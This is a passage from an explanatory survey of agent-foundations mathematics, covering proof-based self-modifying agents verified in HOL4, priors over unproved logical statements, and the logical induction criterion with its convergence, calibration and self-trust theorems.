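All of this was theoretical until MIRI's Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, implemented part of it in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein feared that theory alone would give a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties were.

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) work with two copies of the logic HOL. Outer HOL is the logic that the prover runs, and inner HOL is a formal description of the same logic within outer HOL. They proved theorems of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". Earlier work by Kumar and others had shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, where a model is a mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms.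 Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that builds a model in which each inner expression has the same meaning as its outer counterpart. So if inner HOL proves φ, φ is true in that model and therefore also true in outer HOL. The software is about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script.

Gödel's second theorem means that outer HOL has to assume more than inner HOL does. The extra assumption is that there is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual ways of building bigger ones. Proofs in inner HOL cannot use this assumption. If they assume one such cardinal, outer HOL needs two, and in general n + 1 cardinals in outer HOL support inner proofs that assume n. The assumptions therefore get weaker at each level, as in the descending tower.

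To avoid running out, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented *model polymorphism*, a later form of parametric polymorphism. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the code that decides on replacements. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and every version it leads to, behaves safely for t updates. The current version installs v only with a proof of this statement:

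For every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

The software turns such a proof into the conclusion that Safe(t, v) holds if there are t + 1 cardinals. Each update therefore uses up one cardinal, but it also leaves the system with one fewer update to get through. If every version v that the current one can install is safe for t updates, the current version is safe for t + 1. So t + 1 cardinals are enough for t + 1 updates, and the current version satisfies the same requirement as v. Because the requirement covers every t, no version has a weaker one than its predecessor.

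The whole argument assumes t nested cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this holds in a model built from a still larger "Mahlo" cardinal, an assumption that is not unusual in set theory but goes far beyond what ordinary software verification needs.

They left building the operating system, or any agent that modifies itself, to future work, and MIRI gave toy agents inside HOL as the next goal. The software does not support new axioms, since those may be unsound, so it cannot handle a successor that adds axioms to its logic. The main unexpected difficulty was that HOL lets one definition apply to many types of object, so the software has to match each use of such a definition to its inner copy separately.

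### False axioms and faulty steps

All these repairs require trusting some set of axioms, and a consistent set can still include a false one. For example, Peano arithmetic remains consistent when the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is added to it.

In the descending tower, the contradiction appears one level above the starting system. The starting system proves that Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1, and therefore that the starting system does too. The next level assumes that everything the starting system proves is true, so it proves 0 = 1, and from that everything else. An agent at that level would approve any successor, though someone could at least find the contradiction.

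With parametric polymorphism, the system proves that k = 0 instead of reaching a contradiction. It proves that it proves 0 = 1, and its special axiom implies that 0 = 1 would then be true if k were above 0. A guarantee of safety for k steps therefore covers only the present step, and the agent will approve a successor that does harm one step later.

Weaver shows that with the same false axiom, his system stays consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other statement then becomes assertible too, so his rule for acting allows every action that any statement could permit. His guarantee against this holds only if the starting axioms are true.

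In Ahrenbach's logics, an agent can hold a false belief but cannot know anything false, so a false axiom would have to count as a belief. The logics contain no procedure for finding or revising such a belief. Fallenstein and Kumar's theorems explicitly assume that certain cardinals exist. If those cardinals do not exist, the theorems remain correct but no longer guarantee that an approved update is safe.

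The repairs also don't protect against execution errors. In each construction with a successor that acts on proofs, the parent reads the successor's code and concludes that it will act only when a valid proof exists. If a hardware fault makes the successor accept an invalid proof, that conclusion is false and the argument built on it no longer applies. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore treat verifying the operating system's proof checker as a separate task. They checked their own derivations in HOL4, which protects against mistakes in their reasoning but not against faults in the computer that later runs the system.

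Weaver's rule removes a safeguard by letting the machine act on its assistant's report that a proof exists, without checking the proof itself. Checking every line wastes time if the assistant never errs, but it would reveal a bad step. Without that check, the machine will miss the bad step unless a separate trusted checker catches it.

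## Early methods for giving probabilities to unproved statements

An agent that acts only on proofs cannot act on a statement until it has proved or refuted it. To act sooner, it needs a probability for the statement. Coherent probabilities don't help, because they already give every theorem probability 1 and every disprovable statement probability 0. Allowing a sensible 88% for "91 is prime" therefore requires giving up part of standard probability theory. Philosophers had proposed at least three ways of doing this before MIRI took up the problem.

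### Three ways to relax logical omniscience

Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) counts a statement as possible for a person as long as that person does not know it is false. Someone who has not yet factored 91 can therefore treat "91 is prime" as possible, whereas the standard theory requires every logically impossible statement to have probability 0. Hacking gives up the requirement that certainty carry over from premises to conclusions. A person may know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B, because they have not put the two together.

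Daniel Garber's 1983 paper on logical omniscience starts from a puzzle about evidence. Astronomers had known since the 19th century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity implies the extra shift, and physicists became more confident in his theory. A coherent reasoner could not have learned anything from this, since it would already have been certain of the orbit and of everything the theory implied. Garber's answer is that Einstein learned a logical fact. He treats "A implies B" as a basic statement with a probability of its own, and adds one rule:

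P(B | A and "A implies B") = 1.

A reasoner can then be unsure whether A implies B, find out, and update by Bayes' theorem. Garber doesn't require certainty about logical relations in general, but he still requires it for statements that are true because of "and", "or" and "not" alone. Recognizing all such statements can still take a lot of computation. A truth table for 300 basic statements has 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 10⁹⁰, and no known method is fast in every case.

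Haim Gaifman, in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, drops the assumption that probabilities must cover a whole language. As Demski describes the idea in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), the reasoner gives probabilities to a finite set of statements, and these have to fit only those deductions whose every line is in the set. Gaifman's example is the 17th-century scholar Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. In 1903 Frank Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, so Mersenne's belief contradicted his other beliefs about multiplication. By Gaifman's standard, Mersenne was still coherent if his set of statements left out the lines of that calculation. A reasoner with more time can use a larger set, which constrains its probabilities more.

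These proposals restrict the probabilities a limited reasoner may assign, but they leave it a very wide choice. Before the reasoner divides 91 by 7, for example, it may give "91 is prime" a probability of either 3% or 88%.

### What a good prior should do

In January 2015, MIRI released *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, a technical report by Soares and Fallenstein. If a program searches for a certain proof and prints "found" or "not found", one of these outputs is logically impossible, but a logically uncertain reasoner cannot tell which, so it has to consider both. Soares and Fallenstein asked what such an "impossible possibility" is, and what prior (a set of starting probabilities) a reasoner should have over these possibilities. They thought no satisfactory theory existed yet.

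The mathematician Jeremy Hahn wrote up a workshop that tried to list what a good prior should do. One condition is that a sentence of length ℓ should get a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ), unless logic forces it to be 0. This stops the prior from practically ruling out something that might turn out to be true. Another is that a reasoner that learns that 90% of a long list of statements are true should give each statement on the list a probability of about 90%, unless logic demands otherwise. Participants devoted most of the workshop to making this second condition precise, and Hahn reports that the existing priors failed it.

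### Building a theory at random

One of those priors, Demski's, builds a theory at random. A simple grammar generates sentences one at a time, with short sentences more likely than long ones. Each sentence joins the theory unless it contradicts the sentences already there. The process never ends, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that it joins the theory at some point.

These probabilities are coherent. A logical truth never contradicts a consistent theory, so it joins the theory as soon as the grammar generates it, and its probability is 1. If A implies B, a theory that contains A will eventually contain B, so B is at least as probable as A. The theory eventually contains either a sentence or its negation, but never both, so their probabilities add up to 1.

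No program can run this process exactly, because there is no general test for whether a set of sentences is consistent, so Demski approximates it. To estimate the probability of A, a program builds a theory by adding random sentences one at a time. After each addition, it searches for a contradiction for a limited time t and removes the new sentence if it finds one. It stops once the theory contains A or its negation, records which, and starts again with a larger t. As t grows, the program misses fewer contradictions, and the share of theories that contain A approaches A's probability under the exact process.

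If a statement's proof takes longer than t to find, the program treats the statement as if it had no proof and evaluates it by how well it fits everything else. Demski expects the probability of a general law would then tend to rise as more of its instances turned out to be true. He does not prove this, and he says even unlimited true instances would not raise the probability to 1.

The prior runs into trouble with Peano arithmetic. A reasoner that wants to know how likely A is, given Peano arithmetic (PA), needs

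P(A | PA) = P(A and PA) / P(PA).

But Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, because it has a separate induction axiom for each property. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, explains that Demski's prior treats these axioms independently, so the probability that all of them are true is zero. For example, if each axiom has a 99% chance of joining when all the earlier ones have, the chance that the first 1,000 all join is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the number of axioms grows. With infinitely many axioms, the fraction becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

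Putting all the axioms into the theory at the start would prevent the reasoner from ever weighing Peano arithmetic against a rival theory. The forum post *asymptotic logical uncertainty a modification to the demski prior* describes a better repair, which its author developed with Fallenstein and Demski. The repaired method draws random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and either the whole list joins the theory or none of it does. A short program can print all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so they can join together. If that program is k bits long, the chance of drawing it first is at least 2^(−k), which may be tiny but is enough to make the fraction meaningful.

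According to another post, *a problem with the modified demski prior*, this repair makes the prior lose the good properties of Solomonoff induction when predicting observations. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. The post's argument is only a sketch, with an acknowledged gap at the end.

### Why coherent probabilities are out of reach

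Other coherent priors over arithmetic must also be approximated. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, worked out how far from computable such priors are. They start from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for inductive logic, the project of analysing evidence by giving probabilities to sentences. The language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, so it must at least include arithmetic. The probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable by a program.

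The framework they examine first comes from Gaifman and Marc Snir (1982). It describes the ways the world might be with a set of mathematical models, which can differ about empirical matters but all contain exactly the ordinary natural numbers. It makes three assumptions about probabilities:

- A sentence that is true in every model has probability 1. This includes every truth of arithmetic, whether or not anyone can prove it.
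- If two sentences are never true in the same model, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities.
- The probability that some number has a given property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, …, n has it. This is called *Gaifman's condition*.

Mercier and colleagues prove that no probability function of this kind is *arithmetically definable*, meaning no formula in the language of arithmetic specifies its values. Definability is a much weaker requirement than computability. For example, halting is definable, because a program halts exactly when some number encodes a complete run of it, but no program can decide in every case whether a given program halts.

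The proof uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly those numbers that encode true sentences of arithmetic. If there were such a formula, Gödel's coding would yield a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was false. If a formula defined the probability function P, another formula could express that P gives a given sentence probability 1. By the first assumption, P gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1, and it gives every false one probability 0 because its negation is true. The second formula would therefore pick out exactly the true sentences, contradicting Tarski's theorem.

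Dropping Gaifman's condition does not help when every model has the same numbers, because Mercier and colleagues show that the condition then follows from the first two assumptions. They also show that the condition causes the same problem even when models can have different numbers and the reasoner starts out certain only of what Peano arithmetic proves. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it proves the earlier statement "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1" for each particular n, so any finite number of cases together have probability 1. Gaifman's condition then gives probability 1 to the statement for all n, which is the unprovable claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Applying the same reasoning to more complicated statements makes the reasoner certain of every truth of arithmetic.

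Gaifman and Snir knew about the problem and asked only for P to be definable on simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the arithmetic that made the language useful. They instead replace truth with provability. Theorems of Peano arithmetic get probability 1, and probabilities add when Peano arithmetic proves that two sentences are incompatible. This is coherence in the sense that Demski and MIRI use, and some coherent functions are definable. One way to build such a function is to go through all sentences in order and accept each one unless the theorems and the sentences already accepted refute it. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. A weighted average of several such functions also gives probabilities in between. A program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right values, but no one knows at any stage how far off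 the current guess is.

These functions are still not computable. Suppose a program could calculate a coherent P to any precision. It could then be used to go through all the sentences of arithmetic, choosing each sentence or its negation so that the probability of all the choices being true together stays above zero. At least one option always works, and the program would eventually find one. Every theorem would be chosen, because its negation has probability 0. The choices would therefore form a computable, consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and settles every question in its language, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. A program also can't approximate P by producing only better and better lower bounds, because a lower bound for "not A" gives an upper bound for A.

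Mercier and colleagues think a function that can only be computed in the limit is useless to finite reasoners, because nothing guarantees how fast the guesses improve. They suggest looking for a middle ground, perhaps using a rule like Garber's and "impossible worlds" that may contain contradictions. Their theorems don't rule this out, since they apply only to probabilities that are already coherent. MIRI's researchers had meanwhile looked for a different kind of middle ground by setting standards for the guesses themselves.

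### Respecting logical relations before finding the proofs

Requiring the guesses to become coherent eventually is too weak a standard. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that a program could give a statement any probability until it found a proof, then switch to 1. That wouldn't help someone who needs an estimate for a computation too large to run.

Their standard concerns whole sequences of statements. A sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is *quickly computable* if a program can write out the nth statement in an amount of time that is at most polynomial in n. Writing out a statement can be much easier than proving it. Let Mₙ(φ) be the probability that a method gives to φ at stage n, and let ⊥ again be a contradiction. The method is *inductively coherent* if it meets three conditions:

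1. Mₙ(⊥) approaches 0.
2. If a sequence is quickly computable and each statement provably implies the next, Mₙ(φₙ) converges to some value.
3. If three sequences are quickly computable, and for each n it is provable that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1. There need not be a proof of which one it is.

The third condition is the main reason that the probabilities of a sequence of theorems approach 1. Suppose every φₙ is a theorem and every statement in the other two sequences is ⊥. Then it is provable that exactly one of φₙ, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, so their probabilities must approach a total of 1. Since Mₙ(⊥) approaches 0, Mₙ(φₙ) must approach 1.

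One example is the sequence of statements "2^(2ⁿ) − 1 is composite" for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on. The numbers are 15, 255, 65,535, …, and all are multiples of 3. Their length roughly doubles each time, so trial division soon becomes hopeless for a method that hasn't detected the pattern, but the statements stay short. An inductively coherent method must assign the nth statement a probability near 1 by stage n, once n is large enough. This would hold even for a sequence whose shortest proofs grew faster than exponentially. By similar arguments, the method gives nearly equal probabilities to provably equivalent statements, and its estimates for any single statement converge to coherent probabilities.

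Garrabrant and colleagues show that a version of the random-program prior meets this standard. At stage n, the method runs 2ⁿ random programs for 2ⁿ steps each and rejects a program's list if a proof of length 2ⁿ or less shows that it contradicts what the method has already accepted. Suppose one of the programs prints the true statements about composites. At a late enough stage, the method has time to detect and reject any earlier program whose list conflicts with them. It therefore accepts the true list, including later statements that nobody has proved yet.

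The method is far too slow to use, since it has to allow for every possible set of random programs. Soares accepts this because the aim was to show that some computable method could work. A more serious limitation for safety is that all the guarantees hold only in the limit. At any particular stage, the method may assign probability 1 to a statement it has not proved. A technical adviser at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, pointed this out in one of the reviews that Soares was answering.

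### Learning from frequencies

The 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is too far out to calculate, and a reasonable guess is that it has a 10% chance of being a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent method to give this answer. Their own algorithm accepts or rejects all of a program's statements together. If a program prints "digit n is not a 7" for every n, about 90% of its statements are right, but the algorithm rejects them all once it can check a digit that is a 7.

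Demski's original prior has a similar weakness. Suppose it is conditioned on the information that 90% of a million statements are true. Any particular statement could still be one of the 100,000 false ones, so both it and its negation are consistent with that information. Whichever the grammar generates first is added to the theory. Because the two are almost the same length, either is about equally likely to come first, so the statement gets a probability close to 50% instead of the 90% that Hahn's statistical condition requires.

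*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) turned this kind of problem into a test based on Benford's law, under which the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For a first digit of 1, that is about 0.301.

The powers of 3 provably follow this law. A power 3ᵏ begins with a 1 when the part of k × log₁₀(3) after the decimal point is less than log₁₀(2). Because log₁₀(3) is irrational, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of them are less than log₁₀(2). Among just the first 20 powers, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, six begin with a 1, which is 30%.

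The *Benford test* uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast, written 3↑ⁿ3. The first term is 3³ = 27. The second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of this third term. The statement "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" is already either true or false, but a reasoner that has to answer quickly can do no better than give it a probability of log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. A method passes the test if it runs within a set time limit and its probabilities for these statements converge to log₁₀(2).

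A programmer could build in the answer, so the paper also defines a general version that covers any sequence of statements whose truth looks like tosses of a biased coin. It is not enough for a proportion p of the statements to be true overall. If every second statement were true, for instance, a reasoner could do much better than 50%. The definition therefore considers every program that can quickly pick out some of the statements. If the program is k bits long, and r is the proportion of truths among its first m picks, then

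|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant for the whole sequence. The right-hand side is about as much as the results of real coin tosses would stray from p. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 have this property, since nobody has proved it.

Their algorithm passes the general test by comparing a statement with others like it. For each candidate probability, it tries each short program that picks out a class of statements including the one in question. It then checks whether a second short program can narrow that class so that the known proportion of truths is close to the candidate. A mismatch counts for more when the class is simple and contains many settled statements. The algorithm chooses the candidate whose worst mismatch, weighted this way, is smallest.

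Like inductive coherence, this is a guarantee about the limit. Only the first two numbers in the sequence are small enough for anyone to check, so no physical machine could learn 0.301 from that sequence alone. The algorithm also gets provable statements right only indirectly. If A is provable, the algorithm's answers for A, "not not A", "not not not not A" and so on converge to 1. If A is neither provable nor refutable, it is unclear whether they converge.

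### Answers that arrive late

A reasoner that learns from frequencies gets the answers to short computations long before the answers to long ones, and must keep making predictions in the meantime. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) treats this as a problem of combining forecasters when there is no limit on how late an answer may arrive.

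A standard approach gives more weight to forecasters with better records, but those records can be misleading when answers are delayed. Suppose one toss of a fair coin decides a million answers, which arrive only after all the predictions are in. The right prediction is 50% every time, but if the coin lands heads, a forecaster that always predicts heads will have a million correct answers from one lucky toss. If each toss decides far more answers than all the earlier tosses combined, the latest one always dominates the record. Soares describes an environment built from fair coins in which this effect leads the standard method to make near-certain predictions. He adds that giving old results less weight does not solve the problem.

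Garrabrant and colleagues instead score forecasters on a small selection of their predictions, chosen so that the results are independent. In the coin example, this could mean counting one answer per toss. The lucky forecaster then gets credit for a single success, and over many tosses the forecaster that predicts 50% scores better.

They prove that their algorithm converges to the best possible predictions, but only under strong assumptions, including that one of the available forecasters already makes such predictions for the sequence in question. Their bounds on how long convergence takes are very weak, and their analysis mostly treats answers as random, although the outputs of real computations are fixed. Soares agrees that the algorithm adds little by itself, and says the interesting question for him was how it related to inductive coherence.

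### Two aims that were hard to combine

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that the researchers could respect logical relations or learn from frequencies, but had difficulty doing both at once. Soares says the simple brute-force methods for the two aims did not fit together.

The two algorithms' designs suggest why neither achieves both aims. The inductively coherent algorithm rejects a list of statements because of one known error, so it cannot use a rule that is right 90% of the time. The Benford algorithm can use such a rule, but it estimates each statement's probability from the frequencies in that statement's reference classes and has no step that makes the probabilities of related statements consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether any method could pass the general Benford test while its probabilities converged to coherent ones.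 Work on combining the two approaches led to logical induction, which they published in September 2016 and which does both.

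## Logical induction

Logical induction achieves both aims through a single requirement about betting. Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) defended the axioms of probability by imagining a reasoner who must accept bets at prices equal to its probabilities. If the probabilities break the axioms, a bookmaker can assemble a *Dutch book*, a set of bets on which the reasoner loses money whatever happens. Only a logically omniscient reasoner can be safe from every bookmaker, because a bookmaker who has divided 91 by 7 can take money from anyone who gives "91 is prime" a probability of 88%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only betting strategies that a computer can work out quickly, and require only that no such strategy can win without limit while risking a limited amount.

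### Prices, traders and worlds

Each day, a *deductive process* can supply the reasoner with newly proved theorems. Dₙ is the finite set of all sentences proved by day n, so it never shrinks as n increases. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

On each day n, the reasoner publishes a probability Pₙ(φ) for every sentence φ, which is also the price of a share in φ. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at that price.

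A *trader* is a rule that produces an order for each day, such as "buy 3 shares of φ and sell 2 of ψ". The size of an order can depend on that day's prices and all earlier ones, but only continuously, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying a whole share just below 50 cents to selling one at 50 cents. A trader is *efficient* if its rule for day n can be written down in time polynomial in n.

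Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so logical induction values a trader's shares using *worlds*. A world marks every sentence as true or false. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. This is a weak test, so "91 is prime" can be true in a plausible world until the deductive process rules it out. In each plausible world, a trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of the shares it has bought, minus the value of the shares it has sold.

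A trader *exploits* the prices if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is then:

A computable sequence of prices P₁, P₂, P₃, … is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem enters the deductive process on day 10, the trader can be down by at most $4.50 before then. On day 10 its ten shares, which cost $5, are worth $10 in every plausible world. It gains another 50 cents each day after that, so these prices fail the criterion because they let a trader make unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.

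A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but neither φ nor ψ is provable. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together. Once the theorem is proved, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader doesn't even need to know what φ and ψ mean. This is how the criterion keeps prices consistent with the logical relations between sentences.

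### Betting on distant digits of π

The criterion also enforces frequencies. For example, if 100 sentences of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7" are each priced at $0.05, a trader can buy one share of each for $5. If about one digit in ten is a 7, about ten of the shares will pay $1 each, so the trader can expect about $10. The trader loses money if fewer than five of the digits are 7s, which has about a 2.4% chance of happening if the digits behave like random ones.

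A single profit of $5 does not count as exploitation, but the trader can keep repeating the bet with new batches of 100 digits. If the prices stay at 0.05, its profits grow without limit. It must also limit its risk, because until the deductive process settles a batch, there is a plausible world in which none of the digits is a 7 and the trader loses the $5 it spent. With twenty unsettled batches it could lose $100, so it waits for one batch to be settled before it buys the next. The criterion allows even an extremely long wait, because it sets no deadline for making money.

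The prices must therefore rise. At 0.08 the trader still expects a profit of $2 on each batch. If they rise too far, say to 0.15, another trader can sell a batch for $15 and expect to pay out only $10. The prices must converge to 0.10 for both strategies to eventually stop working.

The general theorem applies to any quickly computable sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that the deductive process eventually settles and that is *pseudorandom* with frequency p. This means that no efficient way of picking out sentences, even one that uses the market's own prices, finds a group in which the long-run proportion of truths differs from p. For such a sequence,

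Pₙ(φₙ) → p.

For π, this assumes that the distant digits are unpredictable in this way, which nobody has proved. If a quick method could pick out digits that are 7s 30% of the time, a trader would use it, and the prices of the claims that those digits are 7s would have to move to 0.30.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm that computes one. It has four steps.

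1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through all pairs of a computer program and a polynomial time limit. If the program doesn't produce a valid order within its limit, the algorithm treats it as making no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in this list, and trader number k starts trading on day k.
2. **Cap their losses.** The algorithm makes a version of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. It scales down each version's orders so that the version can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses anyway, so some budget is large enough never to interfere with it.
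3. **Combine them.** The version of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b). With these weights, all the versions together can never lose more than $2. If any one of them made unlimited profits, so would the combination, because the others could cancel out at most $2 of the gain.
4. **Set the prices.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

The last step uses an adjustment that adds to each sentence's price the number of its shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. Results below 0 become 0, and those above 1 become 1. The adjustment is continuous because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged.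 At those prices, the combined trader either doesn't trade in a given sentence, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, and it can't profit from any of these.

Suppose there are only two traders and one sentence with price p. One trader considers 0.10 the right price and the other 0.30. Their weighted orders are ¼ × (0.10 − p) and ⅛ × (0.30 − p). At p = 1/6, or about 0.17, the first trader sells exactly what the second buys. If similar sentences turn out to be true 10% of the time, the trader who favours 0.30 keeps losing money. Its budget then limits it to smaller orders, and the price for later sentences moves towards 0.10.

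The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches for fractions that are close enough. On day n it accepts prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, the combined trader never gains more than $1 in total. It therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

### What the criterion guarantees

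The main theorems all have the same kind of proof, which describes a trader that would exploit the market if the theorem were false.

**Convergence.** The price of each sentence settles down to a limit:

Pₙ(φ) → P∞(φ).

If a price kept falling below 0.40 and then rising above 0.60, a trader could buy one share below 0.40, sell it above 0.60 before buying another, and make at least 20 cents each time.

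**Coherence in the limit.** The limiting prices P∞ satisfy the axioms of probability. The limit is 1 for theorems, 0 for refutable sentences, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. If the price of such a sentence fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, halving the limit each time. It would spend no more than $1 on an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world.

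A logical inductor also gives a positive probability to any infinite set of axioms that a program can list and that is consistent with what the deductive process proves. This avoids the undefined fraction that was a problem for Demski's prior. The drawback is that a logical inductor violates Gaifman's condition, because its probabilities can converge to 1 for every instance of a general statement but not for the statement itself.

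A program can compute P∞ only in the limit, so a finite reasoner has to rely on theorems about the prices on particular days.

**Learning patterns before the proofs arrive.** If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is a quickly computable sequence of theorems, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1,

however long the proofs are. Take a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and suppose that no proof covers every input at once. For any particular input, running the program provides a proof, but this may take far more than n days for input n. The price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" on day n still approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust the formulas of Srinivasa Ramanujan after verifying enough of them, even when the later ones were beyond his power to prove.

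The prices also come to reflect relations between sentences, including those that inductive coherence requires. If exactly three out of every seven sentences are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches 3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

**Calibration.** Among the sentences to which a logical inductor assigns a probability near 0.80 when their turn comes, the proportion that are true approaches about 80%, if it converges. It may not converge, because one unpredictable digit of π can decide the truth of a long run of sentences. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion comes back close to the right value infinitely often. The guarantee is stronger for sentences spaced far enough apart that each result can be computed before the next prediction is due.

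### Self-trust without Löb's theorem

If the deductive process includes enough arithmetic, some sentences are about the reasoner's own prices, such as "the price of φ will be above 0.7 on day 1,000". A logical inductor learns to price these sensibly too. Let f(n) be some day after n, and let Eₙ be the expected value of a quantity according to the prices on day n. Then for any quickly computable sequence of sentences,

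Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)] → 0.

Today's price approaches the price the reasoner expects to set later. If the reasoner expected the price to rise, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later.

The self-trust theorem concerns what the reasoner would conclude if it learned its own future opinion. Roughly, for large n,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

Suppose a reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.30 today. Given only that this probability will be above 0.95 next year, the reasoner should now give φ a probability of at least about 0.95, even if it doesn't know what argument will change its mind.

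A logical inductor can assign stable prices even to sentences about their own prices, as in a version of the liar paradox. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is below 0.5". If the price is 0.4, χ is true and traders should buy it; if the price is 0.6, χ is false and they should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, no price would be stable. But orders must change continuously with the price, so at some price in between the trader neither buys nor sells. For a sequence of such sentences, the price on day n converges to 0.5, so closely that no efficient trader can reliably profit by guessing whether it is above or below 0.5.

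Self-trust needs similar care, because a principle with a sharp threshold is false. Such a principle would say that if the reasoner learns that the later price of a sentence will be at least p, its probability for that sentence should be at least p. Let φ be "the price of φ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the reasoner learns that this price will be 0.5 or more, it can conclude that φ is false, so its probability for φ should be 0. The theorem instead uses a blurred threshold, in which a later price only slightly above p counts very little and the weight increases gradually to 1. The later price of φ will be extremely close to 0.5, so the case in which it is above 0.5 gets almost no weight, and φ is not a counterexample to the theorem.

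Löb's theorem does not apply, because the reasoner's axioms never include the claim that whatever they prove is true. The deductive process can be limited to the theorems of Peano arithmetic. The reasoner's self-trust is a pattern in its prices, and it is approximate and holds only in the limit. Löb's argument derives a proof of φ from a proof of □φ → φ, and a high price for a sentence is not a proof of it.

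A logical inductor's trust in Peano arithmetic is similarly limited. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no contradiction has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" does not approach 1. The reasoner comes to expect that no search will find a contradiction, but it does not become certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, just as Gödel's second theorem prevents a proof-based agent from being certain.

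This theorem is about the reasoner's own later prices, so it assumes that the same deductive process will keep producing the same kind of prices. It does not cover whether an agent should replace itself with a different program.

### Recovering from early mistakes

The criterion solves the problem of consequences not yet deduced, at least in the limit, and makes substantial progress on calibration. It does nothing about wrongly specified goals, because a logical inductor has no goals and supplies the same probabilities whatever they are used for. Its results on execution errors are more mixed.

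Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a sequence is a logical inductor. In their example, a reasoner that gives every sentence a price of 0 on day 23 still satisfies the criterion. Their algorithm also recovers if it has to continue from those prices. The combined trader can make only a finite profit on day 23 and no more than $1 on all the other days together, so its total profit is still limited.

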